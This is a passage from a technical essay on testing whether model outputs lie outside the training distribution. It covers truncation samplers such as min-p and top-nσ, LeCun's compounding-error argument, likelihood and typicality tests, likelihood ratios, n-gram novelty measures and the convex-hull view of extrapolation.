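The same paper proposes a way around the ordering problem. The matrix W that turns the network's d numbers into v logits has far fewer columns than rows, so the network can produce only a small family of the possible distributions. If training has reached the lowest loss available within that family, p must satisfy

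Wᵀp = Wᵀp̂

For any token, we can then ask whether some distribution gives it zero probability and still satisfies both this equation and the limit on underestimation. If none does, the token must be possible. In an example with three tokens, at 33%, 50% and 17%, this test accepts the 17% token and rejects the 33% token.

GPT-2 gave "Sw" a probability of 0.22% after "Taylor" and "Hanson" 0.17%, but the test rejected "Sw" and kept "Hanson". "Sw" was probably the more likely of the two because it is similar to "Swift". Such a test could in principle admit 2013 without 2008, but only if the model's high probability for 2008 came from the limits of W. It can't help when 2008 is common in the training text. The gains so far are small. Annotators preferred the new method to the matching threshold by 48% to 47% in one comparison and 43% to 38% in another.

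### The dispute over min-p

Much of the recent argument over truncation concerns high temperatures. Most software applies the temperature before truncating, so the cut-off depends on probabilities that a high temperature has already flattened. In our example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the combined share of the thousand stray tokens from 9% to 86%. Top-p at 0.8 then keeps about 770 of them. Min-p at 0.1 still keeps only the three years, because each stray token remains far less likely than 2009.

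Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p's advantage over top-p on school mathematics problems was larger at a higher temperature. At a temperature of 1, a small model, Mistral 7B, scored 30.9% with min-p and 27.7% with top-p. At 1.5, the scores were 18.4% and 0.7%. On difficult science questions at a temperature of 2, min-p scored 26.3% and top-p 6.5%, but those questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

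Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the evidence and concluded that it doesn't support the claim that min-p is better. The original report of the human study had left out the scores for sampling without truncation, a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 statistical tests on the ratings, and only one still favoured min-p after correction for the number of tests. They also ran the mathematics problems on nine models of various families and sizes, with many settings. When each method could choose from the same number of settings, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. The min-p team ran a second human study and considers its original findings confirmed, but Schaeffer and colleagues read the new data as further evidence against them.

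The two sides may disagree less than this suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p can sometimes help at high temperatures, but object that every method does worse there than at ordinary temperatures. That gives most users a good reason not to care about the benefit, since anyone who wants correct answers can lower the temperature.

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen models at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 1.3. On the models whose accuracy held up, no truncation method improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1, but with only 50 questions per task, he could not rule out a gain of up to 9 percentage points. Six of the models lost between 17 and 38 points on a multiple-choice test when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. On the fragile models where he tried truncation, every method recovered some of the loss.

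La Rosa's findings on those losses bear directly on whether an out-of-distribution output is a false one. In all six models, the share of responses that ran out of space or never gave an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share that gave a wrong answer didn't rise, so truncation was preventing gibberish rather than wrong answers.

Several of min-p's creators have since found that another method, top-nσ, works better at high temperatures. It keeps the tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, compared samplers on 29 models. Between temperatures of 1 and 2, the median number of tokens allowed rose from 1 to 14 for min-p and from 2 to about 90,000 for top-p, but stayed at 1 for top-nσ. Temperature divides the logits and their standard deviation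 by the same number, so it doesn't change which tokens top-nσ keeps. At a temperature of 1, Roush and colleagues found little difference between most of the methods. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) gets the same stability as top-nσ by placing the cut-off at the steepest drop in the sorted logits.

### LeCun's argument about long answers

We have already seen that a small risk at each token becomes a large one over a passage. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned this into an argument that models which write one token at a time are doomed. According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, his slides considered the probability e that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

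P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Chance of error per token, e | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.0001 | 99.0% | 90.5% |

With an error rate e of 1% per token, about one answer in three is still correct after 100 tokens, and one in 23,000 after 1,000. Better training can lower e, but each tenfold reduction only allows answers about ten times as long for the same chance of being correct. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun still regarded large language models as essentially a dead end.

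His boundary differs from truncation's because a token can be very likely and still be outside the set of correct answers, as 2008 is. Truncation removes the part of e that comes from stray tokens, but can slightly increase the part that comes from plausible mistakes.

### Whether errors are independent and constant

Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. But an exact version of the formula doesn't need it:

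P(correct) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

Here eₜ is the chance that token t takes the output outside the set of correct answers, given that all earlier tokens kept it inside. The simple formula follows if we assume eₜ is the same at every step and for every question.

Errors often cluster in particular answers. Suppose a model never errs on half its questions and errs on 2% of tokens on the other half. Its average error rate at the start is 1%, as before, but it answers 57% of questions correctly at 100 tokens, compared with 37% under the simple formula, and 50% at 1,000 tokens, compared with almost none. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the simple formula to puzzles and describes it as an upper bound, because one error can make the next more likely. But if a single error is enough to spoil an answer, correlated errors can also raise the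 success rate, as in this example, because further errors in a spoiled answer make no difference.

The error rate also varies within an answer. In "Obama was inaugurated in 2009", the year is much harder to get right than the word "in". *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) similarly separates tokens by whether they depend on distant parts of the text. If only one token in 100 has a 1% chance of being wrong and the rest have none, a 1,000-token answer has ten risky tokens and is correct about 90% of the time.

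But eₜ could also rise as a text gets longer. Roush and colleagues made ten models write 16,000 tokens of fiction each, blocking the token that would normally end the text. Even at a temperature of 1, quality fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5 with every truncation method they tried. Top-nσ usually allowed only one token at each step, so stray tokens can't be the main reason for the decline. However, the test is unusual because it forces models to continue a story after they would have stopped.

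### Whether a model can recover from an error

Suppose a model writes "He took office in 2008. No, that was the election; he took office in January 2009." If this counts as a correct answer, "2008" did not take the output outside the set of correct answers, because a correct continuation was still possible. So the e in LeCun's formula has to be the probability of an error that the model won't correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and says the open question is whether errors in trained systems with a verifier are independent and unrecoverable.

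We can add recovery to the model. Let sₙ be the chance of being on a correct path after n steps, e the chance of leaving it at each step, and r the chance of returning to it:

sₙ = (1 − e) × sₙ₋₁ + r × (1 − sₙ₋₁)

In the long run, s settles at r / (r + e). *Faith and Fate* (2023) derives this value as an upper limit when the chance of recovery is at most r. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the limit is 91%. With r = 0, it is zero, as in LeCun's argument. So even an unreliable ability to correct mistakes can prevent the exponential decline.

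Some systems seem unable to recover from errors. *Adversarial Error Correction for Visual Autoregressive Generation* (2026) studied a model that draws an image in stages from coarse to fine. When the experimenters added a patch of noise at the fourth stage, the model treated it as part of the picture, and the difference from the clean version grew at every later stage. Mistakes can also spread in text. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a mathematical model in which every earlier error adds to the chance of a new one, so the error rate grows exponentially with the number of steps. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

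Coding agents are a better test of long answers, because their changes either pass the project's tests or fail them. Roush and colleagues gave a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, up to 500 steps to fix each of 50 real software problems. At a temperature of 1, it fixed 46% to 56% of them, depending on the sampler. If the agent wrote 10,000 tokens per problem, a 50% success rate would imply an e of about 1 in 14,000. However, the agent receives an error message when a command fails and can try again, so repairs presumably account for much of its success. The experiment can't distinguish rare errors from frequent ones that the agent repaired. The formally checked proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026 also show that long outputs can be correct, although staff helped to prepare them.

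At a temperature of 1.5, the same coding agent fixed 48% of the problems when sampling with min-p and none with top-p. Roush and colleagues suggest that each stray token pushes the model a little further out of distribution, until it can't recover. LeCun's argument therefore seems to describe a badly sampled model fairly well. It is much less convincing as a limit on models at ordinary temperatures, where e can be very small and models can repair many errors.

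A reply in *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, on LessWrong, accepts that a generated text can drift out of distribution as it gets longer, but denies that this by itself makes the text incoherent or false. The new theorem among our test outputs, for example, is out of distribution but still coherent and true.

Length also counts against using a token cut-off to judge a whole document, because each extra token is another chance of rejection. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) explains that the probability of a sequence under truncation is the product of its tokens' truncated probabilities, so a single discarded token makes it zero. Finlayson and colleagues measure a cut-off's strictness by the share of tokens in human writing that it rejects. If that share is 1% and rejections are independent, only about one in 23,000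 human documents of 1,000 tokens would pass without a rejection.

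## Likelihood and typicality of whole sequences

Low total likelihood fails as a test of whether a document is out of distribution, because the most likely output can be one that the model would almost never produce. The test seems fairer than rejecting a long document over one discarded token, since it judges the document as a whole, and researchers have long suggested it for images.

### A hundred flips of a biased coin

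If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the probability of getting all heads in 100 flips is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and ten tails has a probability of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. All heads is therefore about 3.5 billion times as likely as any one of those sequences.

Yet nobody who flips this coin should expect 100 heads, because only one sequence has that many, and about 17 trillion have 90:

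| Heads | Number of sequences | Probability of each | Probability of all of them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00003 |
| 95 | 75 million | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| 90 | 17 trillion | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.13 |
| 80 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.001 |

A minimum likelihood cannot reject the run of 100 heads without also rejecting every other sequence, since all the others are less likely. For example, a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁴ would accept all heads and reject 55% of the sequences the coin produces.

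### Entropy and the typical set

The information content of an outcome is −log₂ of its probability, in bits. For this coin, it is 0.152 bits for heads and 3.322 bits for tails. The entropy, H, is the average information content of the outcomes that the coin produces:

H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per flip

The typical set contains the sequences whose own average is close to H. For a sequence x of n flips, the condition is

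| −(1/n) log₂ p(x) − H | < ε

A sequence with 90 heads averages exactly 0.469 bits per flip, so it is in the set for any ε. The sequence of all heads averages 0.152, so it is outside the set unless ε is larger than 0.317. With ε = 0.2, the set contains every sequence with 84 to 96 heads. These are about one in 770 billion of all possible sequences, but together they have 97% of the probability. For any positive ε, the set's total probability approaches 100% as the number of flips grows.

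The condition tests only one number, so it can miss other oddities. If the coin gives 90 heads in a row and then 10 tails, we would suspect that somebody had swapped it, but the sequence is as typical as any other with 90 heads.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Locally Typical Sampling* that the theorem requires a process whose rules don't change with position and whose statistics could be learned from one long sample. A language model that stops at the end of its answer doesn't meet the second requirement, so the typical set is a useful idea for real answers, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't fully hold.

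### Likely translations and likely photographs

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, looked for the most likely German translation of each of 2,169 English news sentences. Translation programs at the time used beam search, which keeps a few of the most likely partial translations at each step and can therefore miss the most likely complete one. Stahlberg and Byrne used a search that always finds it. Every added token lowers a translation's probability, so their program could safely abandon a partial translation once it was less likely than a complete one already found.

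For 51.8% of the sentences, the model's most likely translation was the empty string. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 30.3 with beam search and 2.1 with exact search, which always finds the most likely translation. Beam search gave decent translations partly because it failed to find the most likely one for 57.7% of the sentences.

An empty translation consists of one token, the marker that ends the text, so its probability has only one factor. If the marker has a probability of 0.1% at the start and each token of a good translation has a probability of 70%, a good translation of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.08%, slightly less than the empty one. At 40 tokens, the empty one is over a thousand times as likely. In the experiment, the empty translation was the most probable one for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens.

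Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, since a translator has no reason to leave a sentence blank. But the error in our example is small, because sampling from that model would produce a blank only once in a thousand tries. The error matters when we search for the single most likely string. These were dedicated translation systems from 2018 and 2019, and a larger one already gave fewer blanks, at 25.8%. Meister and colleagues later argued that such failures needn't mean a model is bad overall, because highly probable text carries little information and is likely to be dull.

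Image models failed in a similar way. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then compared the likelihood it gave to new photographs from CIFAR-10 and to photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. For images, the likelihood is usually a density, which is the probability of a small region divided by the region's size. The paper reports it in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood:

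| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| New photographs from CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| House numbers from SVHN | 2.389 |
| An image of one constant colour | 0.589 |

Each image has 3,072 dimensions, three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels, so the gap of about one bit per dimension comes to roughly 3,300 bits per image. The density of a typical house-number image is therefore about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical animal or vehicle image. Two other kinds of image model also assigned higher densities to house numbers, and averaging five copies of Glow didn't correct this.

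Nalisnick and colleagues traced much of this to variance. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house-number images vary less around those averages, so they lie nearer the centre of the distribution, where the density is higher. Making any of the photographs greyer raised its likelihood. For the same reason, a six-fingered hand against a plain wall might well have a higher density than an ordinary hand in front of a bookcase.

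*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) warns of a distribution mismatch in the house-number dataset. That mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, and those digits come from a different dataset.

### Testing for typicality

One repair is to flag outputs that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) propose this in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They illustrate it with a bell curve in d dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d standard deviations away, which is about 55 for 3,072 dimensions. If the image at the centre is plain grey, it has the highest density, but the samples never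 look like it.

Their test takes a batch of M images and computes

| average of −log p̂(x) over the batch − H |

They estimate H as the average of −log p̂(x) over the training images. They then draw many batches of the same size from held-out data, compute the difference for each, and set the threshold at the value that 99% of these differences fall below. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It wrongly flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

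But the test has little information when it gets a single image, and it fails if the unfamiliar images have the expected average likelihood. With a different model, trained on images of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 printed letters. For a Glow model trained on celebrities' faces, the likelihoods of photographs of animals and vehicles were closer to the expected average than those of new photographs of faces, so no threshold on this distance could reject the animals and vehicles and keep the faces.

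The test has a more basic problem when applied to a model's own output, because long samples from p̂ are nearly always in the typical set of p̂, whatever mistakes p̂ contains. Text sampled at a temperature of 1 will therefore rarely fail a typicality test against the model's own distribution, even when it repeats the myth that we use only ten per cent of our brains or gives an invented birthday.

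The test can catch text that the sampling method has distorted, including gibberish from a high temperature, which is too unlikely, and text stuck in a loop. Looping text is too likely because models often assign a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs.

### Typicality at every token

A text can also reach a typical average by combining a nonsensical opening with a very predictable ending. Meister and colleagues rule this out by requiring every token to be typical. They argue that people avoid words that convey much more or much less information than the context leads a listener to expect. When they measured human writing with language models, each word's information content tended to be close to the entropy of the model's distribution at that point.

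Their method, locally typical sampling, sorts the possible tokens by the distance

| −log₂ p̂(x) − H |

where H is now the entropy of the next-token distribution. It then keeps the nearest tokens until their probabilities add up to at least τ. We can try this on the Obama example from the previous section, where 2009, 2008 and 2013 had probabilities of 0.62, 0.21 and 0.08, and a thousand stray tokens shared the rest. The entropy is 2.40 bits:

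| Token | Information content | Distance from the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.25 bits | 0.15 |
| 2013 | 3.64 bits | 1.24 |
| 2009 | 0.69 bits | 1.71 |
| Each stray token | 13.44 bits | 11.04 |

The method ranks the false year, 2008, first. With τ = 0.2, it keeps only that year and gives the wrong answer every time. With τ = 0.9, it keeps all three years, and with τ = 0.95, it also keeps 445 of the stray tokens. The stray tokens make 2009 look too predictable because they contribute half of the entropy, even though the model seldom picks one.

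Meister and colleagues designed the method for summaries and stories, where predictability is a bigger flaw, but even there the benefit was small. In a test on stories, people's average ratings for all the sampling methods were between 4.09 and 4.15, and human-written stories got 4.12. Locally typical sampling produced less repetition than top-k or top-p at 0.9, but about as much as top-p at 0.95. *Advancing Decoding Strategies* (2025) presents a variant of the method and notes that enforcing local typicality may reduce diversity.

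### Comparison with a background model

Likelihood can be high for uninteresting reasons, such as a large black background. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the share of black pixels largely predicted how likely a model trained on clothing considered an image. Pictures of digits contain a lot of black, so they scored well. Ren and colleagues therefore train a second model, p̂₀, to capture only the background, and use the score

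log p̂(x) − log p̂₀(x)

An input with a low score counts as out of distribution. The model p̂₀ is trained on the same data after randomly replacing some of the values, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys most of the shapes but keeps the general statistics, so what both models have learned about the background roughly cancels out.

They measured success by AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar example as worse than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure far below that means the detector usually ranks the two the wrong way round.

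| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC of likelihood | AUROC of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| DNA of ten known classes of bacteria | DNA of classes discovered later | 62.6% | 75.5% |

The gain was smallest for DNA, perhaps the most realistic of the three tests, because new bacteria are often close relatives of known ones.

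The objection is that the answer depends on the background we choose. In the coin example, let the background be a second coin and compute the score in bits:

| Background coin | Score of 100 heads | Score of a sequence with 90 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Lands heads 50% of the time | 84.8 | 53.1 |
| Lands heads 99% of the time | −13.8 | 20.8 |

All heads still looks like a better example of our 90% coin than a typical sequence does when the background is a fair coin, but a worse one when the background is a coin that nearly always lands heads. The second background works because we already suspected that anomalies would have too many heads. Ren and colleagues made a similar guess when they tuned the amount of noise on other unfamiliar data, such as printed letters in the clothing experiment. They also show that simulated anomalies can be used for this tuning, but somebody has to decide how to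 simulate them.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density would be unreliable even if the model were perfect (p̂ = p). Density is the probability of a region divided by its size, so it depends on the scale we use to measure size.

Let x be the brightness of a pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let its density be 2x, so that brighter pixels are denser. Now somebody records the same pixels on another scale, z. No information is lost if each x has its own z, but the density changes according to the formula

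density of z = density of x / |dz/dx|

For z = x², the derivative is 2x, so the new density is 2x / 2x = 1 everywhere. For z = x⁴, it is 2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²). Here is what happens to two particular pixels:

| Scale | Density of a pixel with x = 0.5 | Density of a pixel with x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| x⁴ | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The brighter pixel has the higher density on the original scale, equal density on the next and the lower density on the last. The pixels haven't changed, and the probability that x is between 0.4 and 0.6 is 20% on every scale. The example is realistic, because image files generally store brightness on a curved scale rather than in proportion to the light.

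Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, one can choose coordinates that give every point almost any density. Typicality tests have the same problem, because in coordinates that make the density 1 everywhere, every point has exactly the average log-density and passes the test. They also show that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution.

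A likelihood ratio stays the same under a change of scale, because both densities are divided by the same factor. But it requires an explicit guess about anomalies, which is built into the background model. Le Lan and Dinh think it is better to make this guess openly than to hide it in the choice of coordinates.

One could reply that some coordinates are better than others, for example a brightness scale that matches human vision. Le Lan and Dinh would accept that if somebody justified the choice. They also mention a study from the same period that attributes the problem to the models. It assumes that normal and anomalous data never overlap, in which case a perfect model would give every anomaly a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight noise in the pixels makes two collections of images overlap. If they are right, better training alone won't solve the problem.

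The argument applies to pixels when a model treats their values as continuous. It applies less directly to text, because a token has a probability and not a density. If we renumber the vocabulary, "2009" still has a probability of 62%. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that the language and the way text is divided into tokens are also choices. A sentence with 12 bits of information averages four bits per token if the vocabulary splits it into three tokens, and two bits if it splits it into six.

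### Length and paraphrase

We can't avoid that dependence by going back to the total, because the total mostly measures length. At three bits per token, an ordinary answer of ten tokens has a probability of about one in a billion, and an equally ordinary one of 100 tokens has a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰. Dividing the total number of bits by the number of tokens, as the definition of the typical set does, makes the two comparable. When Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the translation with the highest average log-probability per token, the empty translations disappeared and the lengths were about right. The BLEU score, measured on about half of the sentences, was still slightly lower than that of plain beam search (36.4 against 37.0).

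Averaging also hides small mistakes in long texts. In our example, "2008" has 1.6 bits more information content than "2009", so replacing one with the other in a 1,000-token biography changes the average by 0.0016 bits per token. If information content varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of three bits, the averages of such biographies will differ by about 0.1 bits anyway. Even one of the stray tokens, at 13.4 bits, would change the average by only 0.013 bits.

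Paraphrase causes a different problem, because a claim's probability is divided among its wordings. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 60%, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and a false claim a probability of 10%, spread evenly over ten. Each wording of the true claim then has a probability of 0.06%, and each wording of the false one 1%. A cut-off at 0.5% would accept every wording of the false claim and reject every wording of the true one.

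Entropy has the same weakness because it combines uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to say it. If each text has one meaning, then

H(text) = H(meaning) + H(wording, given the meaning)

*Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of research on the languages that artificial agents develop, describes measures similar to the last term. When the entropy of messages for a given feature is high, the agents are using synonyms for it.

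Suppose we ask two models for someone's birthday. One gives any of 365 dates with equal probability, always in the same format. The other always gives the correct date, but phrases it in one of 365 equally likely ways. Both have an entropy of 8.5 bits, and each possible answer has a probability of 1/365, so neither likelihood nor typicality can distinguish the two models. To tell them apart, we have to add up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning, as Wagner and Abend suggest for claims.

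## Distance from the training data

Adding up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning still relies on p̂, which contains the model's own mistakes. We can avoid this by measuring how far an output is from the training data. Researchers have done this by comparing wording, and by treating images and texts as points in space.

### Searching trillions of tokens

The simplest comparison looks for the output's exact words in the corpus. Reading the whole corpus for every search would take far too long, so Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, used an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For a corpus of eight words, "she won in 2008 he won in 2012", the list is:

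| Position | Text from that position onwards |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2008 he won in 2012 |
| 8 | 2012 |
| 5 | he won in 2012 |
| 3 | in 2008 he won in 2012 |
| 7 | in 2012 |
| 1 | she won in 2008 he won in 2012 |
| 2 | won in 2008 he won in 2012 |
| 6 | won in 2012 |

Copies of a phrase always end up next to each other in the list. "Won in" begins the last two rows, so it occurs twice. To find those rows, a program looks at the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase belongs in, and repeats the process on that half. Searching five trillion positions takes only about 43 steps. Liu, Min and colleagues indexed five trillion tokens from four public collections. Counting a phrase in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

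The counts also provide an estimate of p that doesn't depend on a neural network:

count(context followed by token x) / count(context)

We can estimate the probability of a token x by counting how often it follows its context in the corpus, where the context is the longest run of tokens just before x that occurs anywhere in the corpus. Unlike softmax, this estimate is often exactly zero, which gives a definite boundary, but one that is far too tight. In a test on human-written documents, the corpus contained only one continuation for more than half of the tokens, and in about a quarter of those cases the writer had used a different one. Treating unseen continuations as out of distribution would therefore reject more than a tenth of the tokens people wrote.

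*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of index to trace the output of OLMo models, whose training data are public. One model's data contain 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The system finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps those least likely to recur by chance, and shows the user up to ten documents that contain each one. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the system found the sentence in several training documents, and a user could open the original web page to see whether it looked reliable.

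Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat a match in the training data as evidence for a claim, or as the cause of the output. "People use only ten per cent of their brains" would probably match many pages, but some repeat the myth and others quote it to correct it.

### How much of an output is new

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, define n-novelty as the share of an output's n-grams that don't occur in the training data. Suppose that the training data contain only two sentences, "Obama was inaugurated in 2009" and "Obama won the election in 2008", and that each word is one token:

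| n | False: "Obama was inaugurated in 2008" | True: "Obama took office in 2009" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 0% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The false sentence joins the beginning of one familiar sentence to the end of another, so it looks less new than the true sentence at every length up to four.

Merrill and colleagues measured the n-novelty of Pythia-12B, an openly documented model, against its training data. For comparison, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the cut-off date of those data:

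| n | New n-grams in the model's text | New n-grams in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 93% | 98% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% |

The model produced unfamiliar pairs of tokens slightly more often than people did, but it also copied long passages slightly more often. Many of the copied passages were boilerplate, such as a stretch of a software licence that occurs 45,000 times in the training data. A model that matched p perfectly would reproduce that licence too. Some of the unfamiliar pairs may come from stray tokens, since the model sampled without truncation. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the share of new ten-token sequences from 93% to 71%, so the result depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

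The share of an output's n-grams that are absent from the training data also depends on n. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) uses only n-grams of length four to six, because nearly all shorter ones occur in the training data and nearly all longer ones don't.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) define a Creativity Index in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*. For each of many lengths L, they find the share of words in a text that belong to no matching sequence of L or more words, then add up these shares. In our toy example, with lengths from three to five, the false sentence scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.4 and the true one scores 3.

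Professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than models such as GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Training models on human preferences lowered their scores by an average of 30.1%. This kind of post-training moves a model's probabilities away from those of web text, yet it seems to make the wording more familiar.

A published text scores zero for originality if the corpus contains it. When scoring older human texts, such as Hemingway's, Lu and colleagues therefore removed every document that copied or quoted them.

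### Unfamiliar wording as a sign of error

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in fiction written by people and by models. An expression counted as creative if it made sense, fitted its context and seemed original. Among the quarter of expressions with the least familiar wording, about 91% of the judgments were that the expression wasn't creative. About a quarter of the creative expressions, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", had more familiar wording than average.

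For OLMo-2, an increase of one standard deviation in the novelty of an expression's wording lowered the odds that it fitted its context by about 38%. In human writing, novelty had no detectable effect. So unfamiliar wording is some evidence of a fault in a model's text, but not in a person's. Perhaps people depart from familiar phrases on purpose more often than OLMo-2 does.

Exact matching also misses slightly altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on stretches of seven tokens, but on stretches longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranks the true source. Every changed name breaks a match, and longer stretches contain more names.

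*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares the meaning of a model's output with the whole pretraining corpus, which should catch paraphrases that an exact search misses. But two sentences that differ only in whether Obama took office in 2008 or 2009 would probably score as very similar on any such measure, so a threshold loose enough to accept paraphrases would also accept the wrong year.

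Exact search works best on our gibberish string, since "elmu quarp" presumably occurs nowhere. It would also mark a new theorem as unfamiliar. For the invented birthday, we could look for documents that contain both the name and the date. Finding none would suggest that the date has no basis in the training data, but we would also find none for the correct date if nobody had published it.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

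We can treat each training example as a point and check whether a new example lies among those points. For instance, a small photograph with 3,072 colour values is a point with 3,072 coordinates. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. On a flat page, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call it interpolation when a new sample lies in the convex hull of the training set, and extrapolation when it lies outside.

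Balestriero and colleagues argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, almost every new sample lies outside the convex hull of the training set, so models almost always extrapolate. This contradicts the common belief that models work well because they interpolate and get worse when they extrapolate. An easier test shows why so few samples fall inside the hull. It checks only whether each coordinate of a new sample lies between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate in the training set. With 1,000 training examples and one coordinate, a new sample passes 99.8% of the time. With 3,072 independent coordinates, it passes on all of them only 0.2% of the time. Every point in the hull passes this test, as do many points outside it, so the chance of being in the hull is even smaller.

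Pixels aren't independent, but Balestriero and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in other ways. They cite a theorem about N training points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that the hull contains a new point approaches 1 if

N > 2^(d/2) / d

and approaches 0 if N is smaller than that. For 100 dimensions, the formula gives about 11 trillion examples.

They also tested features, the numbers that a network computes from an image before it chooses a label. Using a network trained on a large collection of photographs called ImageNet, they picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features and measured how many new images fell inside the hull:

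| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR photographs | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Networks classify new images well even when those images lie outside the convex hull of the training data, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull doesn't indicate that a model will fail. A test that rejected every output outside the hull would reject an image of an ordinary hand as well as one of a hand with six fingers.

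*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) objects that the high dimensionality is only apparent. Images may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, and a model may be interpolating along that surface. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this objection by showing that the number of samples needed for interpolation can grow exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, even when the data lie on a one-dimensional curve.

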